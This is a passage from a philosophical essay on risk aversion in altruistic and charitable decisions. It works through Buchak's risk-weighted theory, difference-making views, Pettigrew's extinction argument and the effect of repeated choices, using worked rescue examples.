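Defenders of the rule can answer that she should make a plan in advance and keep to it. That saves 40 people, but after a good forecast she must refuse an option that her own rule ranks higher. They can also say that a forecast may mislead. There is a 15% chance that she hears good news, chooses G and saves nobody, and a person who cares most about the worst results has reason to fear this. This explains why she prefers not to listen, but she still saves fifteen fewer people on average by not listening.

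### A veil of ignorance

Buchak uses the same formula to argue that benefits to worse-off people matter more. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she imagines, as Harsanyi did, an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in a society. Harsanyi's observer prefers the society with the highest average well-being. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their own place would judge a society only by its worst-off position. Buchak's observer weights probabilities, so the observer's preferences fall between these two.

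The resulting rule starts from the well-being of the worst-off group and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the share of people who get it. In Buchak's example, a policy leaves 20% of people at a well-being of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. The average is 4.01, slightly more than if everyone were at 4. If the function squares the share, the policy scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.1, clearly worse than giving everyone 4. Prioritarians would also favour the equal society. Unlike them, Buchak gives priority by rank, but in *Relative Priority* she denies that inequality is bad in itself.

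This argument doesn't support S, because the observer, like each of the hundred, has a better chance of living under G. The planner gets S from the formula only by applying it to the total number of survivors, and choosing S goes against everyone's interests.

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) shows that the problem is more general. Buchak had not said how to rank policies whose effects on a society are uncertain. One natural method scores each possible distribution of well-being with the rank-weighted rule and then applies the same weights to the scores. Nebel tests this method on two policies, C and D, whose effects on Cat and Dan depend on which of two equally likely states occurs. In the table, the worse of any two numbers gets a weight of three quarters and the better gets one quarter.

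| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value for Cat | Value for Dan | Value for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 |

The method ranks C above D, yet D is better for both Cat and Dan. For each of them, D gives at least as high a chance of reaching any level of well-being, so they would prefer it whatever their attitude to risk. The method avoids a risk to society that no individual faces, just as the planner does when she chooses S.

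We could instead work out what each policy is worth to each person and then apply the rank weights to those values, but this method can choose a distribution that is certain to be worse. If we swap the roles of people and states in the table, C gives Cat 32 in both states and gives Dan 56 or 24, while D gives Cat 32 or 28 and Dan 60 or 32. The distribution under D scores higher in both states, by 39 to 38 and by 29 to 26, but this method values C at 32 and D at 31.5, so it chooses C.

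Buchak's appeal to the veil leads to another method, in which the observer is uncertain both about who she is and about the state of the world. Nebel argues that this method sometimes goes against everyone's preferences and sometimes guarantees a worse distribution. This is damaging because Buchak wants to justify policies to each person by what that person would accept. She could give up the requirement to follow unanimous preferences, but then she would need a value that does not belong to any individual, such as equality, and she rejects that reading of her view. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that the observer should reason as if she had an equal chance of being anyone.

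### Whose caution should count

If attitudes to risk are up to each person, someone who acts for others has to decide whose attitude to use. Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes from reasonable ones. A person who never drives because she might have an accident may be consistent, but she gives too little weight to everything else that could happen. Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's own attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

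The philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more. In his example, eight climbers share a rope, and their leader must decide at once whether to go on or turn back. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to prefer turning back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. However, he finds Buchak's principle too strong, because it would forbid a gamble on someone's behalf even if there were a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object. He proposes averaging the attitudes that the affected people have or may have, with extra weight for the cautious ones, and only when the choice could cause harm.

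Neither principle helps a planner who chooses S, since even the most cautious of the hundred would prefer G.

### The argument about extinction

Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighting, combined with a linear value for total happiness, can favour hastening human extinction. He compares donating to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction with donating to one that works for a painless end to humanity. His unit of value is a year of an extremely happy life, and he considers four futures:

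| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, preventing extinction adds about a billion units on average, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

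Now suppose the donor has *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which makes G worth about 35 lives to her. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and gets a weight of about 0.00000003. The miserable future has a probability of one in ten million but gets a weight of 0.00000015, nearly five times as much. Making survival more likely raises the probability of both futures, and the added misery outweighs the added happiness for her, so she should prefer the charity that hastens extinction.

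With these numbers, a power function favours S over G when its exponent is above about 1.32, and favours extinction when it is above about 1.41. The argument for extinction therefore applies to almost anyone who prefers S for this reason. Pettigrew also argues that, since most people are risk-averse and risk-averse people should count for more, even a risk-neutral donor should choose on people's behalf as if she were risk-averse.

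One way to resist this result is to value a long happy future at more than the happiness it contains. It could be worth more if it also contains art and knowledge that are good in themselves, and a miserable future contains nothing correspondingly bad. Tripling the happy future's value reverses the result if the exponent is 1.5, but if the exponent is 1.6, even multiplying that value by eight is not enough.

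The probability of the miserable future matters more. If it were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, preventing extinction would be the better choice for any exponent below 200, because the middling future would then count for more than the miserable one. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. The result also weakens if the donation improves the futures in which humanity survives, although a more cautious donor may still favour extinction.

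Other critics reject the rule because it recommends ending humanity to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible future. People who turn down risky bets would think this mad, so the rule does not describe their caution well. Pettigrew replies that expected utility theory also has very strange implications at such large stakes. Another objection is that a utilitarian has no more reason to adopt the risk attitudes of the people she affects than to adopt their moral views. Pettigrew answers that a moral view is true or false, whereas an attitude to risk is more like a preference.

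Replacing the weights with exponential utility would make the problem worse. The utility of the miserable future would be 1 − exp(*a* × 10¹⁹), which for any useful value of *a* is so low that almost any chance of that future would outweigh everything else. Pettigrew does not claim to know what we should conclude from his argument, and he does not expect it to change where anyone donates.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

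Under risk-weighting, tiny chances of enormous benefits can still dominate a planner's choices, though the benefits must be larger. Many people hope that some caution would prevent this. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so the planner gives up S for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 40 trillion lives, the same threshold as for the square-root planner.

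For harms, the weights make the problem worse. If the worst result is a vast disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, the planner gives it a weight of 1 − (0.999999)², or about two in a million. That is about twice the weight a risk-neutral planner would give it.

Baker (2024) presents a dilemma in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. If *r* gives every positive probability some positive weight, a large enough prize will always outweigh the other outcomes, however unlikely it is, as Buchak acknowledges. If *r* gives no weight to very small probabilities, it can treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of a penny as if it were just a penny. Other work that Baker cites shows that rules of this second kind either violate dominance reasoning or leave people open to trades that are sure to lose them money.

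Baker's main subject, uncertainty between moral theories, adds a further difficulty. Suppose a planner limits her utility so that no stakes can be vast, but is not sure that this much caution is right. Far more is at stake under the risk-neutral rule than under her cautious one. If she weighs the two rules by how much is at stake under each, the enormous prizes may dominate again. She can avoid this by denying that any further rule applies to people who are unsure which decision rule is correct, but Baker leaves open whether that denial is well motivated.

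### Totals with no expected value

So far the linear planner has always had an expected value to maximize, even when doing so led her to strange choices. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the total value of the future may have no expected value. A gamble's expected value can be undefined even if all its possible outcomes are finite. This happens when very good and very bad outcomes are so likely, relative to their size, that the positive and negative parts of the sum are both infinite.

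Wilkinson's argument that we face such a gamble starts from a point in the distant future beyond which we have no specific evidence. If humanity survives until then, it may have spread into many clusters, so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and if founding is at least as likely as dying out, the clusters' combined lifespan can be enormous. A typical year in a cluster may be good or bad. In Wilkinson's simplified distribution, the probability that the total exceeds *v* falls only in proportion to 1/√*v*, which is too slow for an average to exist. The average is still undefined for someone who thinks this model is probably wrong, because mixing any chance of such a gamble with other prospects leaves the average of the whole mixture undefined.

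A planner who compared options only by expected total value could not then say that G is better than S, or even that saving a hundred people for sure is better than saving nobody.

Weighting probabilities does not solve this problem by itself, although caution does reduce the importance of extreme prizes. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the good and bad sides of Wilkinson's distribution both remain infinite. With a higher power, the good side becomes finite but the bad side stays infinite, so every option comes out infinitely bad. Wilkinson notes that a modified rule could work if it treated outcomes below zero separately and discounted the worst of them too, but he suspects that defenders of Buchak's theory would find this arbitrary. Expected utility theory can also avoid the problem with a utility function that flattens out in both directions, which makes the planner risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking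 about losses.

Wilkinson regards this as a surprising argument for risk sensitivity, but he does not accept it, because the attitude to risk would come from the need to make the sums work and not from anything the planner cares about. He credits the philosopher Johanna Thoma with the related objection that we should first settle attitudes to risk in simple cases and then apply them to hard ones.

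His alternative keeps risk neutrality. The planner ranks an option's possible results from worst to best, leaves out the same small fraction of the probability at each end, and averages the rest. The option's value is the limit of this average as the fraction shrinks to zero. A gamble that is symmetric around some value gets that value. To compare two options, the planner applies the same procedure to the differences between results at the same position in each ranking. Saving a life now therefore counts as an improvement even if the total is otherwise undefined.

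The drawbacks are that this extended theory violates independence, and that trimming equally from both ends is partly a matter of choice, although it is the only way to treat all symmetric gambles sensibly. The theory also implies that if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, is worth more than saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson expects other risk-neutral extensions to agree. A planner who follows his theory would give up S, and also a sure rescue of all hundred people, for the slightest improvement in humanity's chance of surviving into that future.

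## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

Few donors would give up a certain rescue for a tiny increase in safety in the distant future, and many would explain that their money would almost certainly achieve nothing. They object to the risk in their own contribution, since humanity's prospects remain very uncertain whatever one donor does. Someone can value every life equally and still dislike the risk that her own effort makes no difference or does harm.

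A planner who is risk averse about the difference she makes compares each option with a default, usually what would happen if she did nothing. For each way things could turn out, she subtracts the default's result from the option's and applies a concave function to the difference, and she then averages these values. If all hundred people die by default, S makes a difference of 40 lives, and G a difference of 100 or none. She chooses S, whether she uses the square root or exponential utility with *a* = 0.01.

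The view is attractive because people who are safe anyway don't affect the difference the planner makes. The square root still supports S when eight billion other people are alive, which it didn't when she applied it to the total. Distant events don't affect the difference either, so with exponential utility she now backs the project that may save a billion people, whatever happens to the thousand in another galaxy.

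In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) think that risk aversion about the difference one makes is common among donors. They imagine Mustafa, who can give $1,000 to a charity that distributes bed nets or to one that treats children for worms. He thinks each has an even chance of doing no good in the long run. He splits the money, which cuts the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps a quarter, although giving it all to bed nets would do slightly more good on average. Evie prefers a health charity to a project with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing human extinction. Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion explains these choices only if Mustafa and Evie dislike risk in what they themselves achieve. If Evie disliked risk in how the world turns out, she might have more reason to guard against extinction.

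Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, is more favourable to splitting and argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason for it. But if a small donor's rule applies to total welfare, uncertainty about everyone else's welfare weakens that reason, just as it weakened the case for S.

### What would have happened otherwise

The default matters even when there is no risk. In one of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to rescue a child because she wants to be the rescuer, although Abdullah is there and would do it better. She causes the rescue but makes the outcome worse than it would have been without her. Greaves and colleagues therefore define the difference someone makes as a change in the outcome, which removes Jacinta's reason to jump.

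The planner's choice still depends on the default, even though the hundred people face the same two options whatever the default is. Suppose a colleague will carry out one of the two rescues unless she overrules him. If he is about to carry out S, switching to G would save 60 more people or 40 fewer. With *a* = 0.01 the switch scores −0.020, so she does not overrule him. If he is about to attempt G, switching to S scores −0.246, so she does not overrule him then either. She would give up his gamble only for a sure rescue of at least 63 people, but she would accept 38 if nobody else were going to act.

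St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that this looks like a bias towards the status quo, and that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat inaction as special. The bias can be severe, because almost any action changes chance events elsewhere. Suppose a storm has an even chance of killing 200 people next year. Through a long chain of small effects, S would replace that chance with an independent even chance. S makes the storm no more likely, but it has a one in four chance of causing a storm that would not have happened and a one in four chance of preventing one that would. S now scores −0.60, so the planner does nothing and lets the 40 people die.

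### Refusing a better gamble

The same sensitivity leads her to turn down gambles that are plainly better. Suppose an accident will endanger either ten people at the north beach or eleven at the south beach, with equal probability. A lifeboat is at the north beach and can serve only one beach. The planner can leave it there, which saves ten people if the accident happens in the north and nobody otherwise. Or she can move it south, which saves eleven people if the accident happens there and nobody otherwise.

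Moving the boat is the better gamble, since it replaces an even chance of saving ten people with an even chance of saving eleven. But the difference she makes by moving it is equally likely to be +11 or −10. With *a* = 0.01 these have utilities of 0.1042 and −0.1052, which average about −0.0005, so she leaves it where it is.

The margin is small, and a twelfth person in the south would change her mind. But if 70 people were in danger in the north, she would leave the boat there however many people were in danger in the south, because losing the 70 would lower her utility by 1.01 and no gain could raise it by more than 1.

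Greaves and colleagues show that this problem affects everyone who is strictly averse to risk in the difference they make, provided their preferences are continuous. In their example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

If *x* is zero, A and B give the same chances of the same results. But A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes a difference of 0 or 20, so the agent strictly prefers A. By continuity, she still prefers it when *x* is slightly above zero, although B then stochastically dominates A. With the square root, she prefers A for any *x* below 20.

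Her preferences do respect statewise dominance, because an option with a better result in every state also makes a better difference in every state. The problem can arise even when the default's result isn't correlated with the gamble, if the background is uncertain enough. This matters because a defender might also call the examples contrived for relying on that correlation. Suppose the total welfare of everyone else may be far above or below some central value, and the chance that it lies beyond a given distance from that value halves with every additional 100 lives' worth of distance. Then G gives a better chance than S of reaching any given total. Compared with doing nothing, G reduces the chance of a very low total by 25% and S reduces it by 24%. G also raises the chance of a very high total by 50%, compared with 32% for S. So a difference-making planner who chooses S may be choosing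 the worse gamble over totals in the original example as well.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences can't come from pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better. They leave open whether the preferences are morally wrong.

### Two donors

Suppose two groups of a hundred people are in danger, and a separate donor is responsible for each. Each donor can fund S or G for her group. The two gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds, and both donors know this. The table shows how many people survive in total.

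| | Second donor funds S | Second donor funds G |
|---|---|---|
| First donor funds S | 80 | 40 or 140 |
| First donor funds G | 40 or 140 | 100 |

Each donor makes a difference of 40 lives by funding S, and of either 100 or none by funding G, whatever the other donor does. With *a* = 0.01, both therefore fund S, and 80 people survive. If both had funded G, 100 people would certainly have survived. Both donors agree that this would have been better.

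Talking to each other would not help the donors, because even if one promised to fund G, the other would still prefer a sure difference of 40. Risk aversion about the total does not have this effect. Suppose both donors apply the same exponential function to the total number of survivors. If one funds G, the other prefers to fund G as well, because a sure 100 survivors scores 0.632 and an even chance of 40 or 140 scores 0.542. They could still end up with only 80 survivors, but talking to each other would be enough to prevent this.

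Greaves and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If everyone maximises the expected value of the same utility function and assigns the same probabilities, the best combination of choices is always stable, meaning that no one can do better by changing only her own choice. If someone could, the new combination would have a higher expected utility, so the old one would not have been the best. But difference-making agents can face cases in which every stable combination is certain to be worse than some other combination available to them.

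Two people who care about the total but differ in their risk aversion can end up in the same position. Greaves and colleagues suggest that either this shows a defect in at least one person's benevolence, or the definition should exclude such cases. They do not claim that their argument is conclusive. The donors could also avoid this by being risk-averse about what they achieve together, but then it is hard to say why the group should contain only two people. If it includes everyone, the view is close to ordinary concern for the world.

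A dislike of unknown probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose one donor wins if a black ball is drawn from an urn, and another wins if a red one is drawn. Each can bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour, where a win saves ten lives, or on an urn with an unknown mixture of the two colours, where a win saves slightly more. Both may choose the known urn to avoid ambiguity about their own results. But if they choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they would certainly save more lives by both choosing the unknown urn.

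### Reasons to care about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who saved several children has done something significant, while one whose donation happened not to prevent an extinction may feel she gave up the money for nothing. They find this motive understandable but doubt that it helps a donor who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since her preferences conflict with benevolence.

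The attitude need not be self-centred. Suppose a large funder moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, which she thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. Other people may object that the money will almost certainly do nothing, even though the meaning of their own lives is not at stake. This defence is better, but it still permits the worse gambles, and several funders who followed it could together do less good than they might have.

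A donor may also say that she can estimate what her money will add but has no idea how good the world will be overall. This is a good reason to think in terms of differences, but it isn't a reason to be risk-averse about them, because a risk-neutral donor doesn't need to know the total either.

### What it does to charitable priorities

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* estimates how much these attitudes matter in practice. One of its models applies Buchak's probability weights to the difference a donation makes, and counts a project to reduce existential risk as successful only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Another counts reducing the probability of catastrophe as making a difference, but gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates of that reduction. The table compares both models with risk neutrality and with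 aversion to the worst states of the world. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and a negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns.

| Donation | Risk-neutral | Must prevent a catastrophe | Reducing the probability counts | Averse to the worst states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
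| Safer existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both existential-risk projects have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. They might also backfire, and under the first difference-making model the possible harm outweighs the small chance of success. But the safer project keeps its value if lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference. So a donor needs to settle what counts as making a difference before she can decide whether risk aversion rules out such projects.

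The first model reaches its conclusion without extreme caution. Rethink Priorities finds that a donor would fund none of the existential-risk projects if she needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the chance to save ten for certain. If her weights are a power of the probability, preferring S to G already implies a threshold of about 3.1%.

Risk aversion also changes priorities within global health. A road safety campaign with about a 24% chance of success is roughly as good as the Against Malaria Foundation on average, but it loses at least half of its relative value under low to moderate difference-making risk aversion. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the strong result for hens depends on assumptions about how much hens can suffer.

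### Revised versions

St Jules has some sympathy for the attitude and proposes several ways to improve it. In one, the planner scores each option against the default, scores the default against the option, and subtracts the second score from the first. She would then move the lifeboat, with a score of 0.010. But with exponential utility, this method gives larger gains more than proportional weight, so she would choose G over S, and even over a sure 55 survivors. Two donors who each had a sure 55 available would fund G and save 100 people instead of 110.

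She could also replace the concave function with one that flattens out for large gains and large losses, such as the arctangent. She would then also move the lifeboat, because the arctangent treats gains and losses symmetrically. If she divides each difference by 50 before taking the arctangent, she still prefers S to G, by 0.67 to 0.55. But she also prefers A to B in the coin-toss example when *x* is below about 0.8, and the two donors still save only 80 people.

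Another proposal removes the dominance violation by sorting the results. The planner lists the default's possible results from worst to best, does the same for the option, and compares the lists position by position. Moving the lifeboat then makes a difference of 0 in the worse position and +1 in the better one. But her choice again depends on people she cannot affect, and with the very uncertain background described earlier she has to choose G. St Jules notes that she could leave those people out before sorting, but the rule would then no longer respect stochastic dominance over whole outcomes. Sorting does not help the two donors either. If one funds G, the other still makes a difference of 40 in both positions by funding S, and of 100 in one position and 0 in the other by funding G, so she funds S.

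The remaining proposals do not use inaction as the default. If the planner scores S and G each with the other as the default, S scores −0.246 and G scores −0.020, so she chooses G. St Jules points out that such views can favour risky options even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

Another method uses a randomly picked option as the default, so the result depends on what else is on the list. If the list contains S, G and sixteen ways of achieving nothing, the planner chooses G, but with seventeen she chooses S. The number of options is often unclear, since pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right could count as one option or two. In a comment added in April 2026, St Jules observed that if the options are tiny movements, a random one will almost always achieve nothing, so the default is in effect inaction again.

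## Whether risk aversion survives many decisions

The planners so far have chosen between S and G once, but a rescue service makes many such choices. Suppose a planner faces this choice 100 times, with a different hundred people in danger each time. If she always chooses S, she saves 4,000 people. If she always chooses G and the outcomes are independent, she saves 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 500. She saves fewer than 4,000 only if fewer than 40 attempts succeed, and the chance of this is about 1.8%.

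Many people who would choose S once would choose G for the whole series. The table gives the certainty equivalent of G for three cautious planners who apply their rules to the total number of lives saved. The last row gives the number of lives that S saves.

| Rule | One attempt | 100 independent attempts | 100 attempts, unknown success rate | 100 attempts, one coin for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
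| Squared probabilities | 25 | 4,718 | 3,630 | 2,500 |
| Square root of the total | 25 | 4,987 | 4,650 | 2,500 |
| Exponential utility, *a* = 0.01 | 38 | 3,799 | 1,790 | 69 |
| S | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

When the attempts are independent, the first two planners switch to G and the third stays with S. A planner who squares probabilities values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent runs, because the chance that both runs reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. With one attempt, the worse of two runs saves everyone only a quarter of the time. With 100 attempts, two runs rarely differ by much, so the worse one saves 4,718 people on average. The total risk premium rises from 25 lives to 282, but the premium per attempt falls from 25 lives to fewer than three. G saves ten more lives per attempt than S on average, and the premium per attempt drops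 below ten once there are eight attempts, so this planner prefers G from then on.

The square-root planner becomes less cautious as the total grows, so she prefers G from three attempts on. For the planner with exponential utility, the premium is 12 lives per attempt however many attempts there are. Over 100 attempts it comes to 1,200 lives, more than G's average lead of 1,000, so she chooses S. Her valuation depends heavily on very unlikely disasters. More than half of G's expected shortfall from the maximum utility comes from series in which 27 or fewer attempts succeed, which have a chance of about one in 400,000. With 10,000 attempts she still chooses S, even though the chance that G saves fewer people is below one in 10⁸⁰.

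All of this depends on the attempts being independent. If one coin decides all 100 attempts, G saves either 10,000 people or nobody, and all three planners choose S. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the rescues use a new kind of boat that works either 25% or 75% of the time, and the planner thinks the two rates equally likely. Each attempt still has an even chance of success. But however long the series, a planner who squares probabilities never values G at more than 37.5 lives per attempt, because repetition averages out the luck of each attempt but not her uncertainty about the boat's success rate.

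### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering colleagues a bet in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would lose money on the series only if he called fewer than 34 tosses correctly, which has a chance of less than one in 2,000.

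Samuelson thought this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. If the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he would refuse the hundredth bet however the others had gone, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The exponential planner meets this condition, because what she already has never affects her choice between S and G, but the square-root planner does not, since she prefers G once 23 people are safe. Samuelson warned in his last footnote that someone who accepts single bets at higher incomes might reasonably accept a long series. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) shows that, roughly, anyone will accept a long enough series of independent favourable bets unless her utility falls exponentially or faster as her losses grow.

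Samuelson also thought that people misunderstand how insurers reduce risk. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its largest possible loss. Each owner's risk falls when more owners share the same ships. The colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. The equivalent in the rescue is 100 separate attempts, each with an even chance of saving one person. Everyone then has the same chance of living as under G, but the exponential planner values this option at 49.9 lives instead of 38, and prefers it to S, because the hundred people's fates no longer depend on one coin.

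One defense of the colleague is that he should choose whichever option will probably leave him better off. Samuelson showed that this rule leads to cycles. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of a small gain and otherwise a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of a small loss and otherwise a large gain. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z will beat X about three quarters of the time.

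### Letting the series decide each choice

A planner who prefers G for the series may still choose S in each rescue. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that she should not. His first premise is that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer always choosing the option with the higher expected value, provided that the decisions are numerous and independent and that no single one has stakes that far outweigh the rest. The decisions need not be alike, so it doesn't matter that nobody faces the same rescue 100 times. His second premise is that in each decision she should choose the option that belongs to the series she prefers.

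Zhao defends the second premise in two ways. The first appeals to resolute choice, the principle that an agent should pick the best long-term plan and carry it out, even when a step goes against her preferences at the time. The main alternative to resolute choice is sophisticated choice, in which she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best option given that prediction.

Suppose that a planner who squares probabilities uses sophisticated choice over 100 independent rescues and learns each result before the next. In the last rescue, the lives she has already saved are fixed and don't affect her choice, so she takes S. She foresees this in the rescue before, so she takes S there too, and so on back to the first. She saves 4,000 people, although she values the plan of always choosing G at 4,718 lives. She would therefore sacrifice up to 718 lives to bind herself to that plan, even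 though she could follow it without binding herself.

Zhao's other defence appeals to rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Suppose 100 planners each face one rescue, and each prefers S for her own rescue but G for all 100 rescues together. Zhao thinks a planner who chooses S exempts herself from a rule she would endorse for everyone, although nothing distinguishes her from the others.

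She can reply that her choice does not affect what the others do. If they all choose S, she does best by her own valuation to choose S too. This reply works only if almost nobody else takes the risk, because she prefers G once two others attempt it. Her own attempt adds 40.6 lives to the value she puts on the total if two others attempt G, and 48.6 if all 99 do. These planners mainly need to know that others will take the risk too, and a rule is only one way to ensure that.

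Resolute choice is harder to defend at the end of a career. A planner with only two rescues left no longer faces a long series, and she may seem to have no reason to follow the plan she made when she was young. Zhao answers that someone who ignores her long-term preferences is not really thinking of herself as one person over time. But he concedes that an old agent who starts to plan only now may choose the safe option. His argument therefore allows an old official and a young one to make opposite choices in the same emergency, which is hard to justify to the people in danger.

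### Choosing how far ahead to look

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses similar reasoning against Buchak's risk-weighted theory. The theory appeals largely because it seems to explain why someone like Samuelson's colleague refuses one bet and accepts 100. With squared probabilities and a linear value for money, the single bet is worth −$25, and the series is worth more than $4,000. But each bet a person faces is one of thousands of risky choices in her life, including what to eat for lunch and how to get to work. Many decision theorists think a person should make the choice she would make if she considered everything relevant. For a resolute agent who uses Buchak's rule, everything relevant includes all her future gambles, so she should take almost every small favourable bet. The theory then no longer supports the colleague's refusal.

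Buchak's defenders could let people decide how far ahead to look, but Thoma answers that the theory would then give very little guidance. A planner who squares probabilities chooses S every time if she considers her rescues in groups of seven, but G if she considers them in groups of eight. The same attitude to risk supports both choices, so the weights no longer describe a stable level of caution. Defenders could instead drop resolute choice and keep sophisticated choice, but then the planner gives up the 718 lives. Thoma adds that even a sophisticated agent may take the bets if she never knows which will be the last, because she then has no known last bet to reason backwards from.

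Thoma's argument depends on resolution or an open-ended future, and it covers only small stakes.

### Where caution survives

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts that cautious agents often end up choosing the option with the highest expected value, but denies that this makes their theories redundant. One exception is a choice between options with equal expected value. A planner who squares probabilities prefers 50 lives for sure to G, however many times the choice is repeated. After 100 repetitions, for example, she prefers 5,000 lives for sure to a series she values at 4,718.

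A second exception is that the series may have to be extremely long. Wilkinson compares a donation that cures one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101. The second cures only 1% more people on average, and its results vary widely. A donor who values the total by its square root prefers the second only if the choice is repeated at least about 2,540 times. For a donor who uses a logarithm, the figure is about 5,060.

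Wilkinson's figure of 11 repetitions for an agent who squares probabilities is wrong. The chance that at least one of 11 such gambles succeeds is about 10%, so the agent values the series at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the safe option. She would need roughly 320,000 repetitions to prefer the gambles, far more than anyone faces in a lifetime, so the correction strengthens Wilkinson's point.

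High stakes are a third exception, which Zhao also concedes. Suppose that, alongside 100 ordinary rescues, a planner must choose between saving 400,000 people for sure and an even chance of saving a million. The ordinary rescues are far too small to affect the choice, and both the square-root planner and the one who squares probabilities take the sure option. The square-root planner would gamble only if she expected to save about 225,000 people elsewhere, which would require about 4,500 ordinary rescues with G. Wilkinson gives the examples of Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new kinds of wheat. He argues that a theory that differs from expected value only in such cases is still a real alternative, because these are the decisions that matter most.

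Wilkinson's reply about everyday choices is less convincing. He suggests that someone who still wants to play safe in such choices can be more risk-averse than we first supposed. To prefer S over 100 independent rescues, a planner who weights probabilities by raising them to a power would need a power of about 28. She would then value a 90% chance of saving a hundred people at only about five lives.

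His theorem for expected utility also needs a stronger condition than he gives. He claims that an agent who faces enough repetitions will follow expected value if her risk aversion steadily falls, or steadily rises, as the total grows. But with u(*x*) = −exp(−0.01*x*) − exp(−0.02*x*), risk aversion falls steadily, yet the planner prefers S for every number of rescues, because each term favours S. Ross's condition excludes this function.

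### Uncertainty about everything else

A planner can also have reason to choose G in a one-off decision, without resolute choice. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) replaces expected value maximisation with the weaker requirement to respect stochastic dominance. On its own, this requirement does not settle the choice between S and G, since S is more likely to save at least 40 people and G is more likely to save 100. But Tarsney argues that with enough uncertainty about how good the rest of the world is, the requirement supports most of the plausible conclusions of expected value maximisation and avoids most of the strange ones.

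G dominated S in the earlier example of a very uncertain background, where the chance of a more extreme total halved with every additional 100 lives of distance. Any planner who cares about the total and respects dominance must then choose G. For a background of this shape, the same holds whenever the chance halves over a distance of 85 lives or more. Such a planner may still refuse a one-in-a-million chance of saving 41 million people, which has a higher average than S but does not dominate it.

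This is consistent with the earlier result that an independent background never changes an exponential planner's choice, because that result holds only if her expected utility is finite. With *a* = 0.01 and probabilities that halve every 100 lives' worth, very bad totals are so likely that her expected utility is minus infinity with either option, so it cannot rank them. If the probability of bad totals falls fast enough, her expected utility is finite, she prefers S, and G does not dominate it. Tarsney's argument therefore depends on how likely extreme totals are, as well as on how uncertain the planner is overall.

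The argument also requires the background to be independent of the choice, or nearly so. A donor who doesn't know whether insects can suffer is uncertain about both the total welfare in the world and what her donation to protect insects achieves, and these uncertainties are linked. A very uncertain background also has the drawback that it can favor long shots. If the chance halves only with every 600 million lives' worth, even the one-in-a-million gamble dominates S. Someone who thinks the distant future could contain trillions of people may well be that uncertain.

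### Choosing as one of many

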